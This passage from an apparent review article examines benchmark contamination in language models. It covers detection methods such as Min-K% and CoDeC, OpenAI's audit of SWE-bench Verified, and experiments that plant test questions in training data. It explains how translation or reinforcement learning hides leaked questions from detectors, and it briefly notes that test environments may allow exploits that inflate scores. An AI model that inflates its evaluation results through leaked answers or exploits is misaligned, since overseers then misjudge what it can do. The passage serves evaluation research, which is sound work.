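Cost is the obvious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that their rankings began to settle at around 96 models. If one frontier training run cost $100 million, 96 runs would cost $9.6 billion. Training each model on a quarter of the data would cost less, but the scores would describe weaker models that had seen fewer copies of each text.

Bordt and Pawelczyk offer a partial solution to this problem. They did ten experiments in a single training run, changing 1.8% of the data in total, and found that the experiments hardly interfered with one another. Developers could use the same approach to withhold a few chosen clusters of problems from a large model. It wouldn't produce a score for every example, and the largest model trained this way so far has 2.7 billion parameters.

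Even with enough money for the experiment, someone would have to find every reworded copy of a problem among trillions of tokens. Outsiders cannot do this because the leading laboratories do not release their training data. A reasoning model that never saw a certain page in pretraining might make different attempts at problems in post-training, so the experimenters would have to repeat that stage as well. Otherwise, the model trained without the page could learn the missing answer from training material written by a model that had seen it.

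## Detecting test questions that leaked into training

Leaving an example out of training requires control over the training run. Most people who use benchmark scores have only the finished model, and often only the text it returns, so they look for signs that the test questions were in its training data. The table lists the main methods and the access each one needs.

| Method | What researchers check | Needs the training data? | Works on a closed model? |
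|---|---|---|---|
| String overlap | Do runs of words from the question occur in the corpus? | Yes, or a substitute such as web search | Only with a substitute |
| Min-K% | Is the model confident even about the question's least predictable words? | No | Only if the company provides token probabilities |
| CoDeC | Do other questions from the same test lower the model's confidence? | No | Only with token probabilities |
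| Question order | Does the model find the published order more probable than a shuffled one? | No | Only with token probabilities |
| Option order | Does the model keep choosing the old letter after the options move? | No | Yes |
| Completion and recitation | Can the model supply missing parts of the item? | No | Yes |

### Matching strings

Developers can search their own corpus for runs of words from each test question. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI flagged over 90% of the examples in some of GPT-3's benchmarks, and Meta reported significant contamination in more than 16% of MMLU for Llama 2.

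A match can be harmless. For example, a reading test that takes its passages from Wikipedia will match almost any corpus, even one that contains none of its questions. Rewording causes the opposite error, where a leaked question goes undetected. "What is the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11)?" contains six runs of eight words. Changing "slope" to "gradient" and "through" to "joining" keeps the exercise the same but breaks all six runs, so a search for eight-word matches would miss it.

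People without access to a model's training corpus can search the web for test questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word runs appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% met this criterion. This method shows which questions developers could have collected for training, but not which ones they did collect.

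### Reading the model's confidence

Text that a model has not met usually contains a few words it finds surprising. Training on the text makes those words less surprising, and Min-K% looks for this change. It takes the K% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, a set E, and averages their log-probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E.

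For a ten-token question with K set to 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, the score is −5.8. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.1, the score is −2.0, which suggests that the question was in the training data. But a question made of ordinary phrases will also score high, even if it was not in the training data.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a different test, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). An example from an unfamiliar test usually helps a model predict the next item, because it shows the format and style. If the model trained on the test, the example adds little and can disrupt what it memorized. The method has four steps:

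1. Measure the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of an item.
2. Put one or more other items from the same test in front of it and measure again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get Δ.
4. Repeat for every item. The score is the share of items for which Δ is below zero.

In tests on 13 models with public training data, CoDeC scored a dataset from the training data higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 50% for random guessing. These percentages are AUC values for whole datasets, not single questions.

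Familiarity with a type of test can also raise a model's CoDeC score. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also rose on MMLU questions it had not trained on. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, and they warn that even a high score does not prove that the dataset was in the corpus. They treat a score as a warning sign if it is above 80% or very different from other models' scores on the same test.

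Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from CoDeC in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they measured CoDeC scores of 45.9% for Qwen3-4B and 14.9% for the older Pythia-1.4B, and concluded that much of MATH is "solvable by recall". The gap suggests that Qwen3-4B was exposed to MATH in training. But CoDeC measures how predictable a question's text is, and the text can be predictable to a model that hasn't stored the answer.

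Another test uses the order of the questions. Many benchmarks are public files in which the order is arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles, the odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 100. The test can detect training on the file itself, but it will miss questions that reached the corpus one at a time, on separate pages.

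### Asking for the missing piece

Closed models often return only text, but researchers can still shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question and see whether the model picks the letter that used to be right. They can also hide part of an item and ask the model to fill it in.

Reddy M and Karmakar did the latter with the same 513 MMLU questions. They hid either a wrong answer option or the longest word in the question, and flagged a question if the model recovered the exact word or at least half of the option's wording. Across six models, this flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions, compared with 13.8% in the web search. They treat the higher figure as evidence of memorization. But they compare the models with random guessing, and a good reader can often fill in a missing word from the rest of the sentence, or might guess that the option missing alongside 2, 4 and 6 is 8.

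Comparing a model's results on a benchmark with its results on similar material from elsewhere helps correct for guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that used SWE-bench, a test in which models repair software. Models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on code from elsewhere. Only the difference between these figures suggests that the benchmark leaked into training, since models may do as well on other code by guessing.

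*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for leaked repairs without testing the model on the repairs themselves. It first tests whether the software project was in the training data by giving the model the start of a piece of the project's code and asking for the next word. The code recurs within the project, and the words are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If a model without exposure would get 10% of these words right, its chance of getting at least 7 out of 20 is about 0.2%. The method then checks whether the repair was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. On three models with known training data, it had an AUC of around 0.9. A positive result shows that the repaired code was probably in training, but not that the model remembers it.

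### How a leak escapes detection

Filters that look for shared strings remove few semantic duplicates, which are items that pose the same problem in different words or code. CoDeC is harder to evade by rewording. Zawalski and colleagues found that CoDeC scores still rose when they trained models on altered versions of a test.

Translating leaked test questions can hide them from several detection methods. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then tested them in English. All four improved, and Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice, because the comparison models did not receive an equal number of other Arabic questions. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, did worse than chance at identifying the leaked questions.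 Reordering the answer options did not reveal the leak either, since the models chose the old letter only about as often as chance predicts.

Reinforcement learning, the stage that produces reasoning models, also hides the signs that test questions leaked into training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on half the questions from six mathematics and science tests, with worked solutions from a stronger model. At first, the better detectors, Min-K% and similar methods, could tell the leaked half from the other half with AUCs of about 73%. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning on unrelated questions, a short run by current standards, those methods were close to guessing.

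The benefit of the leak shrank after reinforcement learning but did not disappear. Before it, the model fine-tuned with the leaked questions averaged 47.2% on the six tests, and a model fine-tuned without them averaged 38.4%. After both received the same reinforcement learning, they averaged 45.6% and 40.5%.

Wang and colleagues trace the concealment to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. The detectors rely on the model being more confident about leaked questions than about others. In the researchers' analysis, clipping makes training raise the model's confidence more on the other questions, which closes the gap. The AUC of a detector based on the model's loss fell by 14 points with clipping and by only 2 points without it.

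When the team instead leaked questions to finished reasoning models as a last training step, almost every detector performed near chance from the start. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but it also became more confident about similar questions it had not trained on, so detectors had little difference between the two sets to measure. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a detector for questions that leak during reinforcement learning. It prompts the model for a second answer in light of its first, and also needs token probabilities.

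The more leaks a detector misses, the weaker the evidence that an unflagged test is clean. Suppose that half of all tests have leaked, and that a detector catches 60% of the leaks and wrongly flags 5% of clean tests. A test it doesn't flag still has about a 30% chance of having leaked. If reinforcement learning reduces the detector to guessing, an unflagged test still has the original 50% chance.

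### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of how well models write software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those with obvious faults.

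In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem report never mentions, so a working repair with a different name would fail.
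- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report didn't ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The first sign of leakage came from OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django, the project the task came from, had introduced such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The Django 4.1 release notes describe it.

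OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. GPT-5 had the official repair in front of it, so a second model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models reproduced something:

- GPT-5.2, given part of one sentence from a report, produced the exact repair.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function, and quoted the four lines that the repair had removed, along with the comment above them.
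- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the problem report and the repair, including line numbers.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which suggests most of the repair. Claude quoted lines that were in the public code before the repair, so they could have come from an old copy of the project. Gemini's answer is the strongest evidence, because nobody can work out a repair from an identification number. OpenAI shows one case per model and does not say how many of the 500 tasks produced similar results.

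### Flawed tests and leaked solutions

Tests that rejected correct work lowered models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, while leaked solutions raised them, and both effects were large enough to matter. The flawed tasks in the audit, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, no model could fairly score above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are worth 6 percentage points.

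The two faults also interact, because a model that remembers the original project can pass an unfair test. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark. Agents failed parts of tasks whose tests relied on an unstated name or file path in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. These tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, but removing these tests did not change the agents' overall ranking.

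OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder leaks and no fix reproduced in full, word for word. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The most common fault was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the feature they were meant to test. One task's tests instead preserved a bug, so any model that fixed it would fail.

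OpenAI's own later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, so flawed tests can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

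The best models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged that about a quarter of the tasks had a main fault other than leniency, such as a test that was too strict or a misleading description. If those faults had made the tasks impossible, no model could have passed 80% of the set. Some models must therefore have passed faulty tasks, by guessing what the tests required, by remembering it, or because the faults were less serious than they looked. The audit did not test for leaks, so it can't show which explanation is right. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* adds that the official test environments may be open to exploits, which would inflate scores without any leak into training.

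### Exposure and dependence

All these methods detect exposure, which is whether an item was in the model's training data, but the dispute over reasoning is about dependence, which is whether the model would have failed the item without that exposure. A model that reproduces the solution to the slope exercise has been trained on it, but may also be able to do the subtraction and division.

Suppose 60 of a test's 100 questions leaked, and a model correctly answers 58 of those and 36 of the other 40. If it could have answered 54 of the leaked questions without the leak, the leak raised its score from 90 to 94. A detector would correctly show that most of the test had leaked, although only four correct answers depended on the leak.

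Comparing a model's repair with the official one does not show whether the model relied on leaked material either. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can arrive at a similar repair from the problem report, or remember the idea behind a repair and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents' successful solutions did not copy the reference code, which is evidence against verbatim recall but not against remembering the idea. Anthropic tries to correct for coincidental similarity with an automated auditor that discounts any overlap a competent programmer would produce. *SWE-bench* and *Section 6*, two pages of an online digest of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describe this method. Mythos Preview kept its lead over the other models however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect tasks.

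Comparing scores with and without the suspect tasks comes closer to measuring how much models depend on leaked repairs. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks they had flagged, the leading submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. The drop attributed to contamination shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests newer models depend less on leaked repairs. But the remaining tasks include many whose repairs developers later replaced, and those may be harder for other reasons.

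In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of SWE-bench Verified models had already seen. Human experts revealed each problem to a model a little at a time and noted when it supplied details they hadn't given it. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled specifics of the repair or the tests. The team then disguised the tasks without changing how the software behaved. They reworded the reports, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and renamed the project's files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example).

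Success rates were 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised tasks. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Exposure was therefore much more common than measurable dependence on familiar code, although a model might still have recognized some of the disguised tasks. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the reports caused almost none. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to navigate the disguised project, but it submitted the same repair.

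Unfamiliar names might simply make any project harder to work on. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's success rate stayed at 17.3%. But that is only 19 solved tasks. If the rate had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Even if the model does depend on familiar names, leaked solutions need not be the reason, since a programmer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it.

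## Experiments that put test questions into training

At best, a detector can show that a model trained on a test question, but not what the model would have scored without it. To measure that, researchers deliberately add test material to one model's training data and train an otherwise identical model without it. The difference between the two models' scores is the exposure effect.

Suppose researchers add 50 of the 100 questions from a test on slope to a model's training data. If the model can only retrieve answers it has seen, its score should rise only on those 50. If it generalizes shallowly, its score should also rise on the other 50, but not on questions about how fast a tank fills, which require the same calculation. If it has learned a transferable procedure, its score should rise on all three sets.

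Many of these experiments start from a finished model, which may already have been trained on the test questions. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) used five pairs of training runs, adding questions from a reading test to the training data of one run in each pair. It claims to measure only the effect of this additional exposure. Using five pairs also gives some idea of how much the effect varies by chance.

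### Up to 3,162 copies of one test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the full MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They kept the total amount of text fixed for each model size, so more copies meant fewer web pages.

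Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test set scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up a large share of the training text, roughly 2% for the largest model and a fifth for the smallest.

Loss fell much sooner than the score rose. The team estimated from the uncontaminated models that loss on MATH would never fall below 3.59, however much compute went into training on the same kind of text. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a loss below that level. The estimate extrapolates a long way from five small models, but it suggests that a leak can make a test's text more predictable without producing any more correct answers.

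Schaeffer and colleagues then tested two altered versions of the problems, one with reworded text and the same numbers, and one with the same text and different numbers. Scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, or at most two problems in 5,000, for every number of copies they tested, up to 316. They conclude that the gains came from memorization, not generalization.

That description fits these models, but they could barely solve competition problems anyway. Those that had never seen the test also scored almost zero on the altered versions. A model that can't do the algebra will fail when its memorized solution no longer fits, so the collapse doesn't show what a more capable model would learn from the same leak. A model can also learn something and still score zero. When the team fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems, the models' loss on the renumbered test problems fell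 in 14 of 17 conditions.

### Sampling temperature and fresh data

The longer a memorized solution is, the less likely a model is to recite all of it when tokens are sampled at random. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model always outputs its most probable token, while at a temperature of one it draws a token at random according to its probabilities. If a model gives each token of a memorized solution a probability of 0.99, it will recite the whole solution every time at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of one, it will recite a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

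Schaeffer and colleagues found this kind of decline, and therefore call high temperature a "truth serum" for contamination. In the largest model, after training on 316 copies, raising the temperature from zero to one cut accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and by nearly 100% on solutions of around 400 tokens. Across all models, the same change roughly halved scores after light exposure and cut them by a factor of up to 40 after heavy exposure.

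A model that can solve a problem can write the solution in many acceptable ways, so one unusual word need not ruin it. But random sampling also causes mistakes in genuine calculations, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a model is reciting. Recitation also does not always fail. The team fitted the loss on the t-th token of a solution with the curve E + A/t^α. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the total loss levels off as the solution gets longer, and a heavily exposed model can recite long solutions almost as reliably as shorter ones.

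Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. More text lowered the loss on MATH for models with little or no exposure but raised it for heavily exposed models. Similarly, in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), models with eight billion parameters memorized planted texts less well when the surrounding corpus was five times larger. In the one-billion-parameter models, material planted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory by the end. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that most of the effect faded, though it remained significant for questions planted 144 times.

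The advantage a model gains from leaked test questions can seem to fade during pretraining and then return after post-training, so testing only the pretrained model can miss it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) planted five copies of GSM8K and of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, early in a further 25 billion tokens of pretraining. By the end of that pretraining, the exposed models had little or no advantage. After post-training on clean data, the advantage was above two percentage points in almost every case, and it reached four in the smallest model.

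### Semantic duplicates in a real corpus

Copies planted word for word are the kind of leak that developers can most easily filter out. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates instead. They searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 in three steps:

1. Turn a 1% sample of the pretraining data, and all of the post-training data, into embeddings. These are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
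2. For each test item, find the 100 closest training items in each of five datasets.
3. Ask a language model whether each pair is a duplicate, and check its judgements against 190 pairs labelled by hand.

They found duplicates for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP. They then applied the decontamination filters that developers have published and some standard alternatives. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

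The definition of a duplicate is broad, however. A training item counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, which includes more general problems and problems that supply the key idea. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm.

One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any consecutive run of numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but only if the programmer thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. A model that made this connection would be transferring a learned method to a problem that looks different. Other MBPP exercises ask for the volume of a sphere or the even numbers in a list, and any large collection of code will contain those.

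The 100% figure therefore shows that Olmo 3 had material from which it could learn to solve MBPP, but not that it retrieved the answers.

### Training on reworded puzzles

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half to measure the effect of semantic duplicates. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), then tested it on the original versions of both halves. They also ran a control test from a related area. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions for training.

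One of the tests, MuSR, contains 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. Its generator builds a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity, and a language model turns the tree into a long story. Each duplicate was a new story based on the same tree, or on a tree with changes that didn't affect the answer. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid. The table shows accuracy in percent, given as a range where the team tried several kinds of duplicate.

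| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen | Control test, before → after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 → 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3 → 67.0 |

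On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Retrieval cannot explain the gain on the unseen half, because the training set contained no versions of those stories. The seen half gained no more than the unseen half, so duplicating particular test items in the training stories apparently made no difference. The model benefited from training on 125 murder mysteries of this type.

The team concludes instead that duplication, rather than similarity of topic, drives the gains. They had also fine-tuned the model on the corpus texts closest to MuSR that were not duplicates, and accuracy barely changed. But they found nothing like MuSR's murder mysteries in the data they searched, so even the closest texts were not very close. A better comparison would use new stories from MuSR's generator that duplicate no test item. The result on the unseen half suggests that these stories would have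 helped as much as the duplicates did.

The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test, an error its developers have since fixed.

### Duplicates at a natural rate

Real training data contains more than test duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture. From their search for MBPP duplicates, they estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given test item. To match this rate in MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 stories. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen stories was as follows.

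| Model | Without duplicates | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | +11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | +9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | +11.4 points |

The Olmo result is the weakest. After five passes there was no difference between the models trained with and without duplicates, and part of the later gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen models showed clear gains by the fifth pass.

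This dose is higher than the word "natural" suggests. The rate comes from MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, which are common, whereas the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. In the experiment, one in 20 training examples was a murder mystery. The rate looks high even for MBPP. At four per 10,000 for each problem, duplicates of its 257 test problems would make up a tenth of the training data, unless many examples duplicate several problems at once.

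### Weak controls and a strong teacher

The claim that these gains are shallow depends on the control tests, and two of the three are poor. TrueDetective is so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, where random guessing gives about 24%, so a moderate improvement in the model's reasoning about suspects might not raise its score. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with those. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat control scores only weak evidence against transfer.

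HumanEval is a much better control for MBPP, because both ask for short Python functions and Olmo 3 could already solve half of HumanEval. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, Olmo 3's HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than its MBPP score did, which is the opposite of what shallow generalization would produce. In the natural-rate experiment, Qwen3-8B also improved modestly on TrueDetective.

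The solutions came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that scores 91.6% on the MuSR stories, so Olmo 3 may also have learned from it how to work through a long text. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions, Olmo 3 reached 81% to 83% instead of 86% to 87%. The stronger model's quality therefore accounts for some of the gain, but most of the gain remained with the weaker one. In the MBPP experiment, Claude's alternative programs had a comment above each line explaining it. Learning to write such comments could help on any programming test, which may be why HumanEval scores improved after training on semantic duplicates but not after training on exact copies.

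### Facts that nobody could work out

In both of these studies, a model could in principle solve the planted problems without having seen them. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removed that possibility. Each of its 2,048 programming tasks leaves out one value and offers four candidates, such as whether to select records with a value of at least 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private list links each task's key, an arbitrary code, to the correct choice. Nothing else in the task reveals the answer, so a model without access to the list has a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

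Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights, for each model and programming language. One adapter trained on the private values for half of the tasks, and the other trained on the rest. For every task, then, one adapter had trained on the answer and the other had not, and both had trained on equal amounts of other material. The exposure effect is the difference in their accuracy on the same tasks.

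| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points | +4.1 | +4.5 |

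The models only picked a value and wrote no code. A fixed program inserted the value and looked up whether the result passed the tests, so the experiment measures access to facts rather than reasoning. The unstated function names in SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests were facts of the same kind.

The effect sizes don't carry over to ordinary leaks. Each fact appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. During testing, Singh reduced the adapters' contribution to between 28% and 44% of full strength, and other settings would have given different numbers. Each adapter was also trained only once, so the results don't show how much the effects would vary between runs.

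Even so, rewording left the effect almost unchanged, because the key stayed in every version of the task. Rewriting a leaked test makes it safe only if the rewrite changes whatever the model uses to recognize the question, which may not be the wording. In the disguised SWE-bench tasks, too, changing the names mattered far more than changing the wording.

### Why rewording destroyed one gain but not the others

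In the MATH experiment, rewording a problem eliminated the gain. In LeakScale, rewording hardly mattered, and on MuSR, reworded training stories worked as well as exact copies. The experiments added different material to the training data of different models, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

The small models had learned long solutions that they could produce only in response to familiar text. In LeakScale, the models had learned to connect a key to one of four values, and the key remained after rewording. Olmo 3 could solve two-thirds of the murder mysteries before the experiment, so it could learn from worked examples how to solve the rest more reliably.

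The number of copies of test questions in training affects whether scores rise at all, but adding more copies does not make the gain more general. Hundreds of copies of MATH produced near-perfect scores and no transfer, while four varied duplicates of each MuSR story raised scores on new stories. The stage of training also matters. Wang and colleagues needed only three copies of six reasoning tests to raise a model's average score from 42.5% to 53.3%, because they added them during fine-tuning, where there was much less other text to dilute them.

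Model size cannot be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues planted questions from several tests in the pretraining data of models with one and eight billion parameters. On some tests, a single copy raised accuracy on the planted questions, but accuracy on other questions from the same tests mostly didn't improve. Planting paraphrases of MMLU questions did not help the models answer the originals. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a sentence refers to, the models did worse on planted questions presented in a new format than on questions they had never seen. The planted questions came with answers but no step-by-step solutions, and the models had no post-training, so they had less to learn a method from than Olmo 3 did.

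Post-training can also change how a model benefits from leaked test questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim put their exposed and clean models through two kinds of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the exposed models had a larger advantage on the leaked tests only. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on two related tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval. The leaked questions were the same in both cases. But GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, and the planted items used the same prompt as the evaluation, so some of the advantage on the related tests may come from familiarity with the format.

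### Test preparation or a learned skill

LeakScale is a useful comparison for the MuSR result. Adapters that had learned half of the private values still scored 25% on the other half, the same as guessing, because the facts were unrelated and knowing one did not help with another. The gain on unseen murder mysteries must therefore come from something the stories have in common, and people disagree about what to call it.

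Someone who thinks models only match patterns can attribute the gain to test preparation. All the stories come from one generator, which gives every suspect the same kinds of facts. A model could learn to check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity and ignore the distractions. Its score would rise by 20 points without the model getting any better at working out who did what in other settings.

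Someone who thinks that models reason can reply that this is what learning a skill looks like. A student who practises on 50 slope exercises and then does better on 50 new ones from the same book has learned something about slopes without cheating.

The disagreement extends to the definition of contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on a random half of a test as contamination of the other half, so it treats the whole gain on MuSR as inflation. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers plant some test questions at known rates, use them to learn how reliably a detector recognizes memorized items, and then correct the score. Their correction keeps any improvement on unplanted questions, because they regard it as generalization rather than contamination. The method in *How Much Can We Forget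 about Data Contamination?* (2024) works only if planting one question has no effect on the others, which was clearly not true of MuSR.

A transfer test could separate the two readings if it changed the story and the logic independently. Researchers could train one model on new murder mysteries from the MuSR generator and another on an equal number of unrelated problems, with the same teacher writing the solutions for both. They would then compare the models on three kinds of question:

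- **New MuSR stories** would confirm that the training had worked.
- **The same logic in a different setting** would test for a skill. For example, an engineer's report might describe two machines, only one of which had the fault, the load and the timing to cause a breakdown.
- **The same kind of story with different logic** would test for a shortcut. Both suspects might have the means, motive and opportunity, but one has an alibi that the reader must piece together from two witnesses.

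If the first model did better on all three, it would have learned to weigh evidence. If it did better on new MuSR stories but not on the machines, and chose the suspect with the alibi as the culprit, it would have learned patterns in the generator's stories. Both models would need to start well above chance and well below a perfect score on every kind of question. TrueDetective did not meet this condition.

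## Tasks whose answers were not in the training data

Researchers can give a model tasks whose answers it cannot have seen in training. If the model succeeds, it didn't retrieve the answer. But it is hard to be sure that the answer was absent from the training data. An altered exercise may have many near-copies on the web. We can be more confident about a program in a programming language created after all of the model's training text was written, and more confident still about the solution to a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved.

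### New school mathematics problems

In 2024, two groups made new versions of GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which most developers then reported scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to the original questions, as we would expect if those models had partly memorized the questions. But the best models' accuracy hardly dropped, so their scores on the old test had been about right.

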